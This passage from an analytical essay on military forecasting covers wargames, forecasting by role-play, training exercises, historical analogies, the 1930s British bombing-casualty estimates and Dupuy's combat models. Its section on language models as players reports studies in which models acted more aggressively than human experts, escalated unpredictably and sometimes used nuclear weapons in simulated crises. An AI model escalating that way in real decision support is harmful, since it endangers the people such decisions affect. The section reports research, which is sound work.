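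"Most scenarios" is easy to misread as a probability, but the share of American victories depends partly on how many hard cases CSIS chose to play. Even if all three base runs ended the same way, the 95 per cent lower bound on the probability of that result would be only 0.37. That bound accounts for luck and the players' choices, but not for errors in the rules. The Washington Times (2023) reports that secret American games often end in Chinese victory. Outsiders cannot tell whether those games use better intelligence, harsher scenarios or more aggressive players.

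Friedman, speaking at Hoover, was suspicious of public games because they also serve as publicity. CSIS did want an audience for its project. According to slides published by the House Select Committee on the CCP, the project aimed to inform public debate and reached five million viewers on social media. Publication also has an advantage, since critics can find an assumption they dislike and ask what happens without it. The finding that America would run short of long-range anti-ship missiles is more reliable than the count of victories because it recurred across very different runs.

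Cancian explained in CSIS's *Report Launch* that a newer series, on a Chinese blockade, had 26 runs. In 21 of them, described in CSIS's blockade report (2025), the designers fixed how far each side would escalate, from boarding merchant ships to strikes on mainland China. In the other five, the players decided. One of the main findings was that Taiwan's natural gas would run out in about ten days if no tankers arrived. That estimate depends on storage capacity and consumption, which analysts can measure in peacetime.

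Even without precise weapons data, players can also expose a gap in planning. In a game reported in April 2026, former officials had to respond to the threat of a nuclear explosion in orbit. Livingstone (2026) writes in *US ‘not prepared’ to respond to nuclear attacks in space, report says* that the organisers found no clear guidance, settled legal position or operational plan for such a crisis.

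### Role-play as a forecast

Few people have checked whether players' choices resemble those of real opponents. Kesten Green, a forecasting researcher, did so in *Forecasting Decisions in Conflict Situations* (2002). He wrote short, disguised descriptions of six real conflicts and asked people to predict what the parties had decided. Some participants gave their own judgement. Others took the roles of the parties and negotiated with one another, and Green counted their final decision as the forecast. He also asked experts in game theory for their predictions.

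| Method | People | Forecasts | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 933 | 158 | 64% |
| Game theorists | 21 | 99 | 37% |
| Unaided judgement | 290 | 207 | 28% |

J. Scott Armstrong, who had studied role-play for decades, found a similar gap in a 2001 review of earlier work. Role-players got 56 per cent of 143 predictions right, while people using unaided judgement got 16 per cent of 172 right. Expertise helped only slightly. Green and Armstrong reported in 2007 that experts on conflict were right 32 per cent of the time across eight cases, against 29 per cent for novices and 28 per cent for guessing.

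Their 2011 study, *Role Thinking*, came closest to what military staffs do. Twenty-seven naval postgraduate students put themselves in each party's position and predicted the decisions in nine conflicts. They were right 31 per cent of the time, little better than chance, while groups of novices who acted out the same conflicts were right 60 per cent of the time. The groups probably did better because each side's move changes what the other wants to do next, and one person thinking alone loses track after a few steps.

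Several features of the experiments limit how far the result can be generalized. The 158 role-play forecasts cover only six conflicts, so they are far fewer than 158 independent tests. Most of the disputes were about matters such as pay, business deals and arts funding, though a later set included a dispute over river water in which countries moved troops. Participants usually chose from a list of possible decisions written by a researcher who knew the answer. Green and Armstrong also promoted role-play, and later tested a rival method of their own, structured comparison with past conflicts.

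The experiments support having separate people play the enemy in military games and make its decisions, instead of asking the planning staff what the enemy would do. When controllers take decisions away from Red, as they did in 2002, they remove the interaction that seems to make role-play accurate. But Green's participants predicted decisions, such as whether a party would settle or hold out. Their success is not evidence that a wargame can predict how many missiles will hit or who will win a long campaign. Even role-players were wrong in more than a third of cases, so their record doesn't justify much confidence in a single game.

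### Language models as players

Expert players are expensive and hard to assemble. Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs Hoover's wargaming programme, notes that even large government games draw on a small pool of people who can play the adversary convincingly. A language model can play both sides thousands of times cheaply, so researchers have begun to compare how models and people play.

*Human vs. Machine* (2024), by Max Lamparth, Schneider and colleagues, provides the most direct comparison between human players and language models. They ran a fictional crisis between the United States and China with teams drawn from 214 national security experts, then gave the same scenario to models including GPT-4. Overall, the models chose much the same actions as the experts, but they differed significantly on particular actions and could be more aggressive. Their choices also depended on which model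 played and whether it first simulated a discussion among the team. The researchers said these discussions showed "farcical harmony". Describing the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference, although such traits should matter a great deal.

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five models each run eight imaginary countries. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Those models are long out of date, but stronger models are not necessarily more cautious. In early 2026, Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three newer models play 21 nuclear crises against one another. The models reasoned in sophisticated ways about deception and credibility, and at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95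 per cent of the games. Without human teams playing the same crises, nobody can say how much of the escalation came from the models and how much from the scenario.

The format may affect human players too. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) cites a hypothesis by the scholar John Emery that abstract, computer-assisted games favour escalation because they hide human suffering. A model that escalates in such a game might be reproducing a flaw that human players share. To tell whether the format or the model causes the escalation, researchers would need people and models to play both abstract and vivid versions of the game.

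Running a model many times reduces only random error. Suppose experts would escalate in 40 per cent of games and a model does so in 60 per cent. After ten runs, the model's rate is uncertain by about 30 percentage points either way, so the difference could easily pass unnoticed. After 10,000 runs, the uncertainty is about one point, but the estimate is still about 20 points above the experts' rate. The runs also share the same training data and scenario text, so any bias in these affects every run. In another 2024 study, Lamparth and colleagues found that rewording a prompt without changing its meaning could alter a model's answers more than the randomness between runs did. Running one wording 10,000 times would not reveal that variation.

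Repetition is more useful when each run changes an assumption. An analyst could have models play the Taiwan invasion at every plausible level of missile accuracy, ship defence and landing skill, and look for the values at which the winner changes. CSIS ran 24 games with human teams, too few to cover many combinations. *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models* (2025) recommends keeping human operators in charge of such simulations. Those operators could also replay the cases near the point where the winner changes, to check that the result did not depend on a move no real commander would make.

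## Military exercises and training-centre records

Exercises provide evidence on things that designers of wargames and models usually have to assume, such as how many vehicles reach their destination, how long an order takes to reach a company, and whether units that have never met can work together. A wargame player can send a brigade a hundred kilometres overnight by moving a counter, but in an exercise real units have to make the journey, where tanks break down, drivers fall asleep and fuel trucks miss turnings.

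Exercises leave out fear and permanent loss. They can't show how many soldiers would keep advancing after seeing friends killed, or how a unit would fight in its third month with half its officers gone. They also leave out secret methods on both sides. An enemy that has found a way to jam a radar will save it for the war, and the force holding the exercise will hide its own best methods from the foreign ships and satellites watching.

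The planners of a scripted exercise decide the order of events in advance, and often the winner too. Scripting is useful for rehearsing a landing or firing live ammunition safely close to other troops. In a free-play exercise, both commanders choose their own moves within safety rules, and either can lose. Only free play can show that a plan fails against someone who is trying to defeat it. Free play is also rarer than outsiders might expect. CIMSEC's *The Navy's New Fleet Problem Experiments and Stunning Revelations of Military Failure* reports that Admiral Scott Swift, the head of the US Pacific Fleet, admitted that until about 2016 the Navy had not realistically practised sinking a modern enemy fleet.

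### Scoring a simulated hit

At the National Training Center in California, the US Army's main desert training centre, weapons fire coded lasers, and soldiers and vehicles carry sensors that detect the pulses. The code identifies the weapon, so a rifle cannot destroy a tank. The centre's *Exercise Operating Procedures* (2025) sets out what a crew must do after each result.

| Result | What the crew may still do |
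|---|---|
| Near miss | Everything |
| Mobility kill | Fire and use the radio, but not move |
| Firepower kill | Move and use the radio, but not fire |
| Catastrophic kill | Nothing |

A mobility kill and a firepower kill on the same vehicle together count as a catastrophic kill. A crew that keeps driving after a mobility kill receives a catastrophic kill as a penalty.

Exercises simulate gunfire with lasers, which can be stopped by a bush, a cloud of smoke or a thin bank of earth that a real shell would pass through. The rules forbid soldiers to exploit this, and observers who travel with the units can overrule the recorded result. At 73 Easting, American shells went through sand piles that would have blocked a laser. In an exercise, the tanks behind those piles would have survived unless an observer stepped in.

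Observers can give a leader a "second life" or bring back destroyed vehicles, and the head of the centre's operations group can restore whole units. This makes sense for training, since a brigade that lost its commanders on the first morning would learn little from the following two weeks. But it means that total kills can exceed the number of vehicles present, and that a unit never has to fight for long at the reduced strength its mistakes have caused.

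### Biggin Hill

In 1936 British scientists expected that radar would soon detect bombers far out to sea, but nobody knew whether the Royal Air Force could use the warning. Sir Henry Tizard, who chaired the government's committee on air defence, wanted to find out before the radar stations were ready. Penley's *Early Radar History* describes how he inspired the RAF to study interception at Biggin Hill, an airfield south of London. Light bombers flew towards a target while ground staff tracked them, mainly by radio direction-finding, and passed the positions to a controller as if radar had supplied them. The controller then directed fighters by radio.

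At first the controllers' calculations were too slow when the bombers changed course, so Tizard suggested a shortcut. The controller drew a line from the fighters to the bombers and measured the angle between that line and the bombers' course. He then sent the fighters at the same angle to the line, on the same side. The two courses and the line form a triangle with two equal sides, so aircraft flying at the same speed reach the meeting point together. If the groups are 40 miles apart and the angle is 60 degrees, each flies 40 miles. Faster fighters arrived early and could wait. If the bombers turned, the controller only had to measure a new angle.

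The RAF learned from the trials that controllers also had to track their own fighters, and pilots got used to taking directions from the ground. When the radar chain was ready, the RAF already had a procedure for using it. In the summer of 1940 this procedure let a limited number of fighters wait on the ground until a raid approached, instead of being worn out on patrols. The trials tested whether people could steer one group of aircraft to another in time, given the bombers' real speed and the controllers' real delays. They were a good guide partly because this test did not depend on a guess about combat.

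The method could tolerate some error by day. A fighter that flies 40 miles on a heading 5 degrees wrong ends up about 3.5 miles from the planned point, and in clear weather its pilot may still see a large formation. At night he might have to come within a few hundred yards to see it. Penley says the results convinced Tizard that interception would work against mass raids by day. According to Bournemouth University's *The Magnetron*, Tizard worried in 1936 that the radar chain could not guide fighters well enough at night or in bad visibility. A team therefore began work on a radar small enough to fit in an aircraft, and in September 1937 the radar detected the battleship *Rodney* in very bad weather.

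The warning was right. When the Germans turned to night bombing in 1940, the RAF's first night fighters were largely ineffectual, and the defence began to work only when Beaufighters with airborne radar arrived, according to the RAF Museum's *RADAR*. The museum adds that low-flying aircraft could escape the original radar chain, so the British developed a second type of station in 1939. The Biggin Hill trials could not have revealed that gap, because they were based on the assumption that radar would detect the bombers. The trials also had not solved the problem of telling friendly aircraft from enemy ones. Three days after Britain entered the war, Spitfires sent to meet a false raid shot down two British Hurricanes.

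### The Fleet Problems

Between 1923 and 1940 the US Navy held 21 large exercises called Fleet Problems, in which two parts of the fleet fought mock battles over hundreds or thousands of miles of ocean and umpires assessed the damage. The Tides of History's *Book Review To Train the Fleet for War by Albert Nofi* (2020) describes ships simulating gunfire with pyrotechnics and searchlights, and says torpedo hits were hard to judge until the Navy introduced dummy torpedoes. A small carrier, the *Langley*, often stood in for a much larger force. Afterwards, officers met, sometimes in the hundreds, for a critique that usually lasted several days.

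In the best-known exercise, held in January 1929, one side had to disable the Panama Canal and the other had to defend it. Each had one of the US Navy's two new large carriers. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Fleet Problem IX*, the attackers could not afford enough fuel to send all their destroyers by a long southern route. Rear Admiral Joseph Reeves proposed going that way with only the carrier *Saratoga* and one cruiser. On 26 January *Saratoga* began launching 70 aircraft before dawn, 140 miles from the canal. The aircraft surprised the defenders and reached the locks at about 7 a.m., and the umpires ruled the locks destroyed.

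The exercise also showed how easily a carrier could be caught. The day before the strike on the canal, enemy battleships emerged from a squall and fired on the defenders' carrier, *Lexington*. She should have counted as sunk, but the umpires ruled her damaged to keep her in the exercise. After the strike, battleships found *Saratoga* in fog and "sank" her, and a submarine "sank" her again a little later, but she carried on. The fleet's commander, Admiral Henry Wiley, criticised how officers had exposed the carriers, while Admiral William Pratt, who had led the attack, thought its result was worth losing a carrier.

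The flight was much firmer evidence than the damage assessment. The pilots took off in the dark, assembled and found a distant target, so the Navy could trust that this was possible. The destruction of the locks was an umpire's opinion, because nobody had bombed them or fired at the aircraft. The Navy did not need a precise estimate of damage to learn that a carrier could strike a long way from the battleships but was in great danger if surface ships found it. That lesson informed the carrier task forces of the Pacific war. The Navy also learned from the exercises that its older submarines could not keep up with the battleships, which CIMSEC says led it to build larger and faster ones.

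These exercises make it hard to credit the Naval War College's games alone for the Navy's preparation. A post on the U.S. Naval Institute's blog quotes the view that the Navy worked out how to fight an air war against Japan through exercises at sea rather than at the college. The same post calls it mystifying that the Navy was so unprepared at Pearl Harbor. American carriers had surprised the base at dawn on a Sunday in February 1932, during a joint exercise with the Army. Finding that weakness in an exercise did not ensure that the Navy would guard against it nine years later.

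Captains could also learn the wrong habits from the scoring. Umpires tended to treat a submarine as lost once aircraft or destroyers had spotted it, so captains learned to stay deep and aim by sound. This seldom worked in the war, and the Navy replaced nearly a third of its submarine captains in 1942, many of them for being too cautious.

### The National Training Center puzzle

In 1991 the US Army's VII Corps destroyed up to 1,350 Iraqi tanks and lost no more than 36 armoured vehicles to enemy fire. But by 1996, American units with M1A1 tanks had fought hundreds of mock battles at the National Training Center in California against an opposing force with simulated T-72s, the best tanks Iraq had. Biddle reports that the opposing force almost always won. He cites an account of an experienced American armoured task force that won in Iraq and then lost badly at the training centre.

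John Nagl, an Army captain, had believed that the opposing force cheated until he spent two weeks fighting on its side at a similar centre in Germany. He wrote in Armor (1995) that its laser equipment was no better than the visitors' and that commanders punished cheats. He thought its greatest advantage was that every driver knew the ground by heart, and its second greatest was reconnaissance. Its scouts usually slipped through the visitors' lines and reported the positions of individual vehicles. One battle in which the scouts could not go out beforehand ended in a draw, the best result Nagl saw any visiting unit achieve.

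Colonel John Rosenberger, who commanded the opposing force in California, gave further reasons in a 1999 essay. His regiment had equipment from the 1960s and 1970s and lost about 40 per cent of its people every year, like the rest of the Army. But according to Rosenberger in *Insights from the National Training Center's Opposing Force, Pt. 1*, its tanks, infantry, engineers and artillery lived and trained together permanently. They practised a few battle drills constantly, and every leader had to pass tests before taking a post. The visiting brigades were temporary collections of units that had rarely trained together. A reader of the essay commented that the Army later organised its brigades much as Rosenberger had wanted, and that the opposing force still usually beat them. If so, organisation was only part of the explanation, and practice on familiar ground probably mattered more.

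The contrast with 1991 suggests that a tank's advantage depends heavily on the skill of the opposing crew. The Americans had similar equipment and training in the Californian desert and in Iraq, and faced nominally the same model of enemy tank. The main difference was that their opponents in California made few mistakes, while the Iraqis made many. American crews also fought very well in Iraq. At 73 Easting, 182 of their 215 shots hit, a better rate than peacetime proving-ground standards, which suggests that their defeats in California were not due to incompetence.

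However, the comparison does not isolate skill. The Iraqis had endured weeks of bombing, while the centre's opposing force had not. Lasers cannot reproduce the M1A1's armour or its ability to shoot through sand. Nagl adds that the opposing force was no longer allowed to destroy headquarters, because visiting units that lost theirs fell apart and could not carry out their next mission, so that rule protected the losing side. An analyst can use the centre's record as a warning against assuming that the next enemy will fight like the Iraqis, but not as a forecast of losses.

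The records are also a poor way to rank American units. The Modern War Institute's *A Clearer Mirror*, by two Army officers, analysed 56 battles by cavalry squadrons and found almost no correlation (−0.009) between the training proficiency a unit had reported beforehand and the scores observers gave it. A sample this small could not rule out a true correlation of about 0.25 even if the battles were independent, which they were not. The centre's staff also often make the opposing force tougher for better units, which would hide any real relationship. Units with experienced leaders and well-maintained vehicles did tend to perform better, though the paper calls its results tentative. The Army still does not collect such data systematically, although auditors first complained about this in 1986.

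### Fighter scores and "sunk" carriers

Air forces sometimes publicise exchange ratios from exercises, and the figures vary enormously.

| Exercise | Reported result | Important condition |
|---|---|---|
| Northern Edge, Alaska, 2006 | The side with American F-22s scored 241 kills for 2 losses | "Dead" opponents could return to the fight |
| Cope India, 2004 | Indian pilots won most fights against American F-15s | The F-15s were outnumbered about three to one and could not use their long-range missiles fully |
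| Falcon Strike, Thailand, 2015, close range | Chinese J-11s beat Thai Gripens 25 to 1 | Both sides fought within sight of each other |
| Falcon Strike, Thailand, 2015, long range | Thai Gripens beat Chinese J-11s 41 to 9 | The Gripens had a longer-range simulated missile |

The Thai results, which a Chinese test pilot gave in a lecture in 2019, show the difficulty best. Adding the two rows gives the J-11s 34 kills for 42 losses, a ratio of about 0.8. That ratio depends on how many fights the organisers began at each distance. It would have been 25 with only close fights and about 0.2 with only distant ones. In a war, the side with the better missile would try to make every fight a distant one. The most useful finding for the Chinese was therefore that their pilots lost mostly in the distant fights, which can't be seen from the combined score.

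The same caution applies to the American results. A plane that returns after each "death" can account for several of the 241 kills. The F-22's stealth and sensors probably gave it a very large advantage, but the ratio does not predict how many enemy aircraft it would shoot down for each loss against an opponent with new radars and tactics. The US Air Force also had a reason to publicize its F-15s' losses, because it was trying to persuade Congress to buy more F-22s when the Indian results came out.

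Submarines have "sunk" American carriers in exercises several times. Sweden's *Gotland*, a small submarine that can run quietly for weeks without surfacing, reportedly got within range of the *Ronald Reagan* off California in 2005. In 2015 the French navy published and then withdrew an account of its nuclear submarine *Saphir* sinking the *Theodore Roosevelt* and most of her escorts in an exercise. Submarine crews usually claim such a kill with a periscope photograph or a simulated torpedo shot.

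Exercises often confine both sides to a limited area so that they will meet and learn something. This greatly helps the submarine. To intercept a ship moving at speed V, a submarine moving at a lower speed v must start within an angle θ of the ship's course, where sin θ = v/V. A submarine moving quietly at 5 knots can intercept a carrier doing 25 knots only from within about 12 degrees on either side of its path, or about 6 per cent of all directions around the ship, before allowing for torpedo range. But a carrier confined to a small exercise area will keep coming back, so the submarine can wait for it.

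The successes in exercises are good evidence that a quiet submarine can get past a carrier's escorts undetected once it is close. They do not show how likely it is that the submarine would find the carrier in the open ocean, that its torpedoes would work or that it would survive. Navies also seldom announce failed approaches, so outsiders cannot calculate a success rate.

### Russia before 2022

Russia's annual exercises were far larger than anything in the West. Russia claimed that about 300,000 troops took part in Vostok 2018 and 200,000 in Zapad 2021. Outside analysts thought the true numbers were much lower, because the defence ministry seemed to count whole units when only parts of them were present. Russian forces practised moving by rail over great distances, coordinating headquarters and firing massed artillery. Many of the final events were scripted displays for political leaders,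 on ranges the troops knew.

Russia's attack on Ukraine in February 2022 differed from these rehearsed operations. Dougherty (2022), in *Strange Debacle*, notes that the plan had no single commander and departed from Russia's doctrine and exercises. Western analysts expected Russia to use its battalion tactical groups, units of about 800 troops that combined infantry, armour, artillery and air defence. Instead, commanders pushed small units forward without support, into ambushes. Many soldiers had not known they were going to war, partly because Russia had presented their deployment to Belarus as another exercise.

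Dougherty argues that analysts wrongly forecast a quick Russian victory mainly because they assumed Russia would follow its doctrine. When Russia turned to a more limited offensive in eastern Ukraine and relied on artillery, it fought more as they had expected. This explanation is persuasive but incomplete, and Dougherty is himself a defence analyst explaining his profession's error. A bad plan does not fully explain why Russian aircraft failed to win control of the air, or why Russian air defences, long considered a strength, did not stop Ukraine's air force from flying. Exercises against a cooperative opponent had given little evidence about either failure.

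Some specialists had foreseen part of the problem. Dougherty recalls that Dara Massicot, an expert on Russia's military, said during a wargame several years earlier that supply and command would limit any complex Russian operation. She and others expected Russian leaders to know this and choose a smaller war. Even when an exercise shows what an army can do, it is weak evidence of which operations its government will order.

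### China's untested military

China has fought no major war since it invaded Vietnam in 1979, although border fighting continued through the 1980s. An 18-year-old soldier in that invasion would now be 65. In January 2026 China's defence ministry announced investigations into Generals Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli, two of the last senior officers who had fought the Vietnamese.

The Chinese military has criticised itself severely. Its "two inabilities" are that its forces are not yet good enough to fight a modern war and its officers not yet good enough to command one. The "five incapables" refer to officers who cannot judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make a decision, deploy troops or deal with the unexpected. In 2014, seven brigades visited Zhurihe, a large training base in Inner Mongolia, and the resident opposing force beat six of them. These admissions are informative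 but may exaggerate the problems, because the leadership also uses criticism to push officers into reform. Losing to a resident opposing force proves little, since American brigades also lost to theirs before and after the 1991 Gulf War.

T2COM, the US Army command responsible for training, describes extensive reforms to Chinese military training in *China Expanding Joint Forces Training Centers and OPFOR* (2026). Guidance issued in 2014 called for more realism, and new training standards followed from 2018. China formed dedicated opposing forces, and the one at Zhurihe resembles an American brigade. The air force is moving from scripted scenarios to free combat against different types of aircraft. At Sanjie, a base for troops who might fight over Taiwan, the mock city covers 0.8 square kilometres and has buildings of more than six storeys. The mock city at the US Army's National Training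 Center covers 0.5 square kilometres and uses many shipping containers as buildings.

Satellite images can confirm that the buildings exist, but not how freely the two sides fight among them. T2COM relies heavily on Chinese state media for what the images can't show. It also has a reason not to underrate Chinese forces, because it prepares American soldiers to fight them. Its evidence that China is putting more effort into realistic training is strong, but its evidence of how much Chinese troops have improved is weaker.

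Timothy Heath, a researcher at RAND, argued in January 2025 that the Chinese military's first purpose is to keep the Communist Party in power, and that political controls, such as having commanders share authority with political officers, would hamper it in combat. T2COM's account, by contrast, describes an organisation that is learning quickly without a war. Dougherty takes a middle view, considering China's force more professional than Russia's but calling its performance in war a "massive unknowable factor".

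Some wars suggest that combat experience matters less than training. In 1991 Iraq's army had recently fought Iran for eight years, while most of the Americans who defeated it had never been in combat. Russia's officers had gained experience in Syria before they failed around Kyiv. Experience of one kind of war may teach little about another, and an army can learn bad habits from fighting a weak enemy. But in the cavalry data from the National Training Center, leaders' experience, including combat experience, was associated with better results. War also exposes false reports and incompetent commanders that an exercise may not, especially if officers' careers depend on the outcome of the exercise.

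It seems that hard training can replace much of what combat teaches, but that outsiders cannot tell whether China's training is hard enough. Pakistan's use of Chinese-made weapons in 2025 does not settle this, because Pakistani crews operated them. Exercises around Taiwan are more relevant, and show that China can put many ships and more than 150 aircraft around the island at once when not under fire. T2COM reports that China's amphibious brigades practise landings every year from about July to September and regularly use civilian ferries. Analysts can measure actual loading times and sailing speeds from these exercises, but can learn much less about how a landing would go in winter seas or how the ferry crews would react to a missile strike.

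## Historical analogies and data on past wars

Exercises can't show how a ferry crew would react to a missile strike, but analysts can look up how crews reacted to attacks in earlier wars. To forecast from that record, an analyst chooses past cases, decides which features make them similar to the new one, uses their result as a starting estimate, and adjusts it for the differences. Forecasters call a set of cases similar enough to provide that estimate a "reference class".

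Usually only a few past cases closely resemble the one being assessed. Suppose, with invented figures, that 30 of 40 past landings against an armed defender succeeded, but only one of the four in which the defender had guided missiles. Those four look more like an invasion of Taiwan, yet one success in four is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 1 to 81 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The analyst can compromise by counting all 40 landings as a few extra cases added to the four. If they count as eight cases, six of them successes, the estimate becomes seven out of 12, or 58 per cent. The analyst chooses the number eight by judging how relevant the wider set of landings is, because the data don't determine it.

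A database's rule for including cases also affects the starting estimate. The International Crisis Behavior project, a database of crises since the First World War, includes a case only if leaders perceived a serious threat, had little time to respond and faced a real possibility of fighting. As IGCC's *Revenge of the Experts* explains, this rule leaves out the border incidents and hostile speeches that came to nothing. An analyst who applied the database's rate of violence to an ordinary border incident would therefore overestimate the danger.

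### The bombing forecast of the 1930s

Between the world wars, British planners estimated how many people German bombing would kill and injure by multiplying the casualties per ton of bombs by the tons they expected Germany to drop. *The Expected Attack* (Titmuss, 1950), a chapter of the British official history, traces this rate to 16 night raids on London in 1917–18, which caused about 52 casualties per ton. In 1924 the Air Staff, who planned for the Royal Air Force, rounded this to 50 for crowded cities and assumed that a third of the casualties would die. In 1938 the department in charge of air-raid precautions raised the rate to 72, after reports that 42 tons of bombs had caused 3,000 casualties in Barcelona that March.

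Other records, including one for Barcelona itself, gave much lower rates.

| Raids | Casualties per ton of bombs |
|---|---|
| London, two day raids, First World War | 121 |
| Barcelona, March 1938 | about 72 |
| London, 16 night raids, 1917–18 | 52 |
| Barcelona, nearly the whole civil war | 17 |
| All of Britain, First World War | 16 |
| Large British cities, night raids, 1940–41 (the actual result) | 15 to 20 |

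The expected tonnage kept rising. For the 1937 estimate, the Air Staff began with 1,710 German bombers that could drop 2,250 tons a day. They assigned a third of the bombers to France and made deductions for weather, defences and wear, which left 644 tons a day.

| Year of estimate | Expected tons a day | Casualties a day at 50 per ton |
|---|---|---|
| 1924 | 100 at first, falling to 50 | 5,000, falling to 2,500 |
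| 1934 | 150 | 7,500 |
| 1937 | 644 | 32,200 |
| 1939 | 700 | 35,000 |

In 1937 a British government committee assumed that 60 days of bombing might kill 600,000 people and injure 1.2 million. Similar assumptions imply just over 1.1 million casualties in September 1939 alone, according to Airminded's *The expected holocaust* (2008). The Ministry of Health sent local authorities a million burial forms. Enemy action actually killed about 60,000 British civilians during the entire war, seriously injured 86,000 and slightly injured 149,000, according to Titmuss's *Arithmetic of Stress*.

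The London sample was poor. In *The Expected Consequences*, Titmuss notes that British anti-aircraft shells caused 130 of its 1,088 casualties and a rush to a shelter caused 28. The Air Staff had also probably underestimated the weight of the bombs. Correcting for these problems gives about 38 casualties per ton, still twice the rate of 1940–41. The more serious mistake was to apply a rate from a few raids to weeks of bombing, during which people would leave the city or take shelter. In London in early 1941, the rate ranged from about 3 per ton in the most thinly populated districts to about 20 in the densest.

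For planning the first weeks, the forecast casualty rate was about three times too high and the forecast tonnage more than twenty times too high. Hospitals and mortuaries have to cope with casualties as they arrive, so daily tonnage matters as well as the total. London received about 8,200 tons by the end of 1941. Even if all of it fell during the nine months of the Blitz, the average was about 30 tons a day, compared with the 700 expected. The attacks also came later than forecast, since Germany did not begin its mass attacks on London until September 1940. Titmuss blames the casualty rate more than the tonnage, which is right for the total, because 57,000 tons had fallen on Britain by the end of 1941, more than the 36,000 implied by the 60-day forecast.

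Barcelona's record over the whole civil war would have given almost the right casualty rate. The Home Office received those figures in mid-1939, but Titmuss could not find out whether the other ministries saw them. The First World War figure for all of Britain is close partly by luck, because it includes bombs that fell far from any city.

Titmuss defends British planners on the grounds that they had a duty to prepare for the worst. However, officials came to treat the worst case as the expected one, and by 1937 most senior civil servants no longer knew where the figure of 50 casualties per ton of bombs came from. Although they were pessimistic about deaths, the scale of homelessness surprised them. Each ton of bombs dropped on a large city drove about 80 people from their homes temporarily and 35 permanently, and by June 1941 about 2.25 million people had lost their homes for at least a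 time.

A forecast can also look right by accident. In June 1940 the scientists J. D. Bernal and F. Garwood estimated the effects of a raid on Coventry by 500 bombers. A government publication later announced that the real raid had confirmed their damage and casualty figures exactly. Titmuss points out that only 330 bombers took part and dropped half as many bombs as Bernal and Garwood had assumed. If the totals did match, the estimates of damage and casualties per bomb were only about half the true figures.

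### Structured analogies

The bombing planners stopped looking for precedents after choosing one. Green and Armstrong (2007), in *Structured Analogies for Forecasting*, tested a procedure that makes this harder. They asked experts to list as many similar past cases as they could for each of eight conflicts, rate how similar each case was, and match its outcome to one of the conflict's possible outcomes. An administrator then derived the forecast from these answers, so the experts could not fall back on their first impression.

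| Method | Correct forecasts |
|---|---|
| Experts' unaided judgement | 32% |
| Structured analogies, all forecasts | 46% |
| Structured analogies, experts with two or more analogies and direct experience of the closest | 60% |

Collaboration between experts did not improve accuracy. The 60 per cent accuracy of experts with two analogies and relevant experience is about as good as the role-play results, but these experts were not a random group. They may have known more in general, or the conflicts that reminded them of several cases may have been easier to predict. The 14-point gain across all the forecasts is therefore better evidence for the procedure itself. With only eight conflicts, however, a few unusual ones could change the percentages considerably.

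The procedure still depends on how the analyst describes the new case. Green and Armstrong later applied it to what they called the "global warming alarm movement". The statistician Andrew Gelman (2013), in *An interesting but flawed attempt to apply general forecasting principles*, liked the approach but found its execution "disturbingly flawed". Searching for analogies to an "alarm" will tend to turn up false alarms, since people seldom use that word for warnings that came true. Similarly, an analyst who calls a coming war a "police action" will find different precedents from one who calls it an "invasion". It therefore helps to have people who disagree about the new case propose the analogies, and to write down the reasons for including each one before looking at how it ended.

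### Dupuy's models

Trevor Dupuy, a retired US Army colonel as well as a historian, drew on dozens of battles at once. His Quantified Judgement Model, which he developed in the 1970s, calculates each side's combat power:

P = S × V × Q.

S is the strength of the side's weapons. The analyst scores each type of weapon for features such as rate of fire, range, accuracy and reliability, lowers the score to account for how widely troops of the period spread out, and adds up the scores for all the weapons. V covers circumstances, including terrain, weather, surprise and whether the side is attacking or defending prepared positions. Q is the quality of the troops, which Dupuy called their combat effectiveness value. The side with more combat power should win.

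To measure quality, Dupuy worked backwards from the results of past battles. He scored each side on how far it had accomplished its mission, how much ground it had gained or held, and how many casualties it had inflicted and suffered. He converted the difference between the two scores into the ratio of combat power that would explain it, then divided this by the ratio that weapons and circumstances alone would give. If two forces are equal in weapons and circumstances but one does as well as a force with a 1.2 to 1 advantage, its relative quality is 1.2. German troops fighting the British and Americans in Italy in 1943–44 averaged about 1.2 by Dupuy's method.

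One objection is that quality then means whatever the rest of the formula failed to explain. If an analyst calculates a new value for every battle, the model will match every past result but can't predict new ones. Errors in the rest of the formula also distort the value. For example, if German machine guns are scored too low, German soldiers will look better than they were.

Testing Dupuy's estimates against other battles can show that something about the German army was consistently better, but not that it was the soldiers. Dupuy's defenders can argue that an army's quality should carry over from one battle to another, so an analyst can estimate it from half the battles and use it to predict the rest. The German advantage did recur in many engagements, which random error would not produce. But a constant error in the weapon scores would also make it recur.

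Analysts can't estimate the relative quality of an army that has not fought by working backwards from its battles. Suppose weapons and circumstances give a defender 0.8 times the attacker's combat power. Multiplying by a relative quality of 1.2 gives a ratio of 0.96, and the defender narrowly loses. With a relative quality of 1.3, the ratio is 1.04 and the defender narrowly wins. An analyst forecasting a war with China would have to guess this value or borrow one from another army. Training records are a weak substitute, since American units' reported proficiency barely correlated with their scores in mock battles.

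In the formula, better equipment also multiplies combat power by the same amount against any opponent. In Biddle's simulation of 73 Easting, however, the value of thermal sights depended on whether the Iraqis had warning of the attack. A formula with one number for weapons and another for quality cannot reproduce that pattern unless the analyst changes the numbers for each situation.

According to the Dupuy Institute, which continues Dupuy's work, Biddle argues that the competing ways of assessing military power are all plausible but none is empirically proven. The institute accepts that nobody has found good empirical support for Lanchester's laws or for the rule that an attacker needs three times the defender's strength. It also notes Biddle's view that forecasts based on how armies use their forces have done poorly, a criticism that applies to Biddle's own approach. A forecast published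 before a war is a stricter test than any fit to past battles, and Dupuy published such a forecast in 1990.

### Measures of national power

Political scientists often compare whole countries instead of individual battles. Their usual index, which Williams explains in *The Balance of Power and War*, averages a country's share of six world totals: military spending, military personnel, iron and steel production, energy consumption, population and urban population. The capability ratio is one country's index divided by the sum of both countries' indexes.

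Equal weights can give odd results. Suppose one country has 1 per cent of the world's military spending and personnel and 7 per cent of each of the other four totals, which gives it an index of 5 per cent. Its opponent has 4 per cent of each of the two military totals and 1 per cent of each of the others, which gives it an index of 2 per cent. The first country's capability ratio is 0.71, so it looks much stronger, although the second has four times as many troops and spends four times as much on its military.

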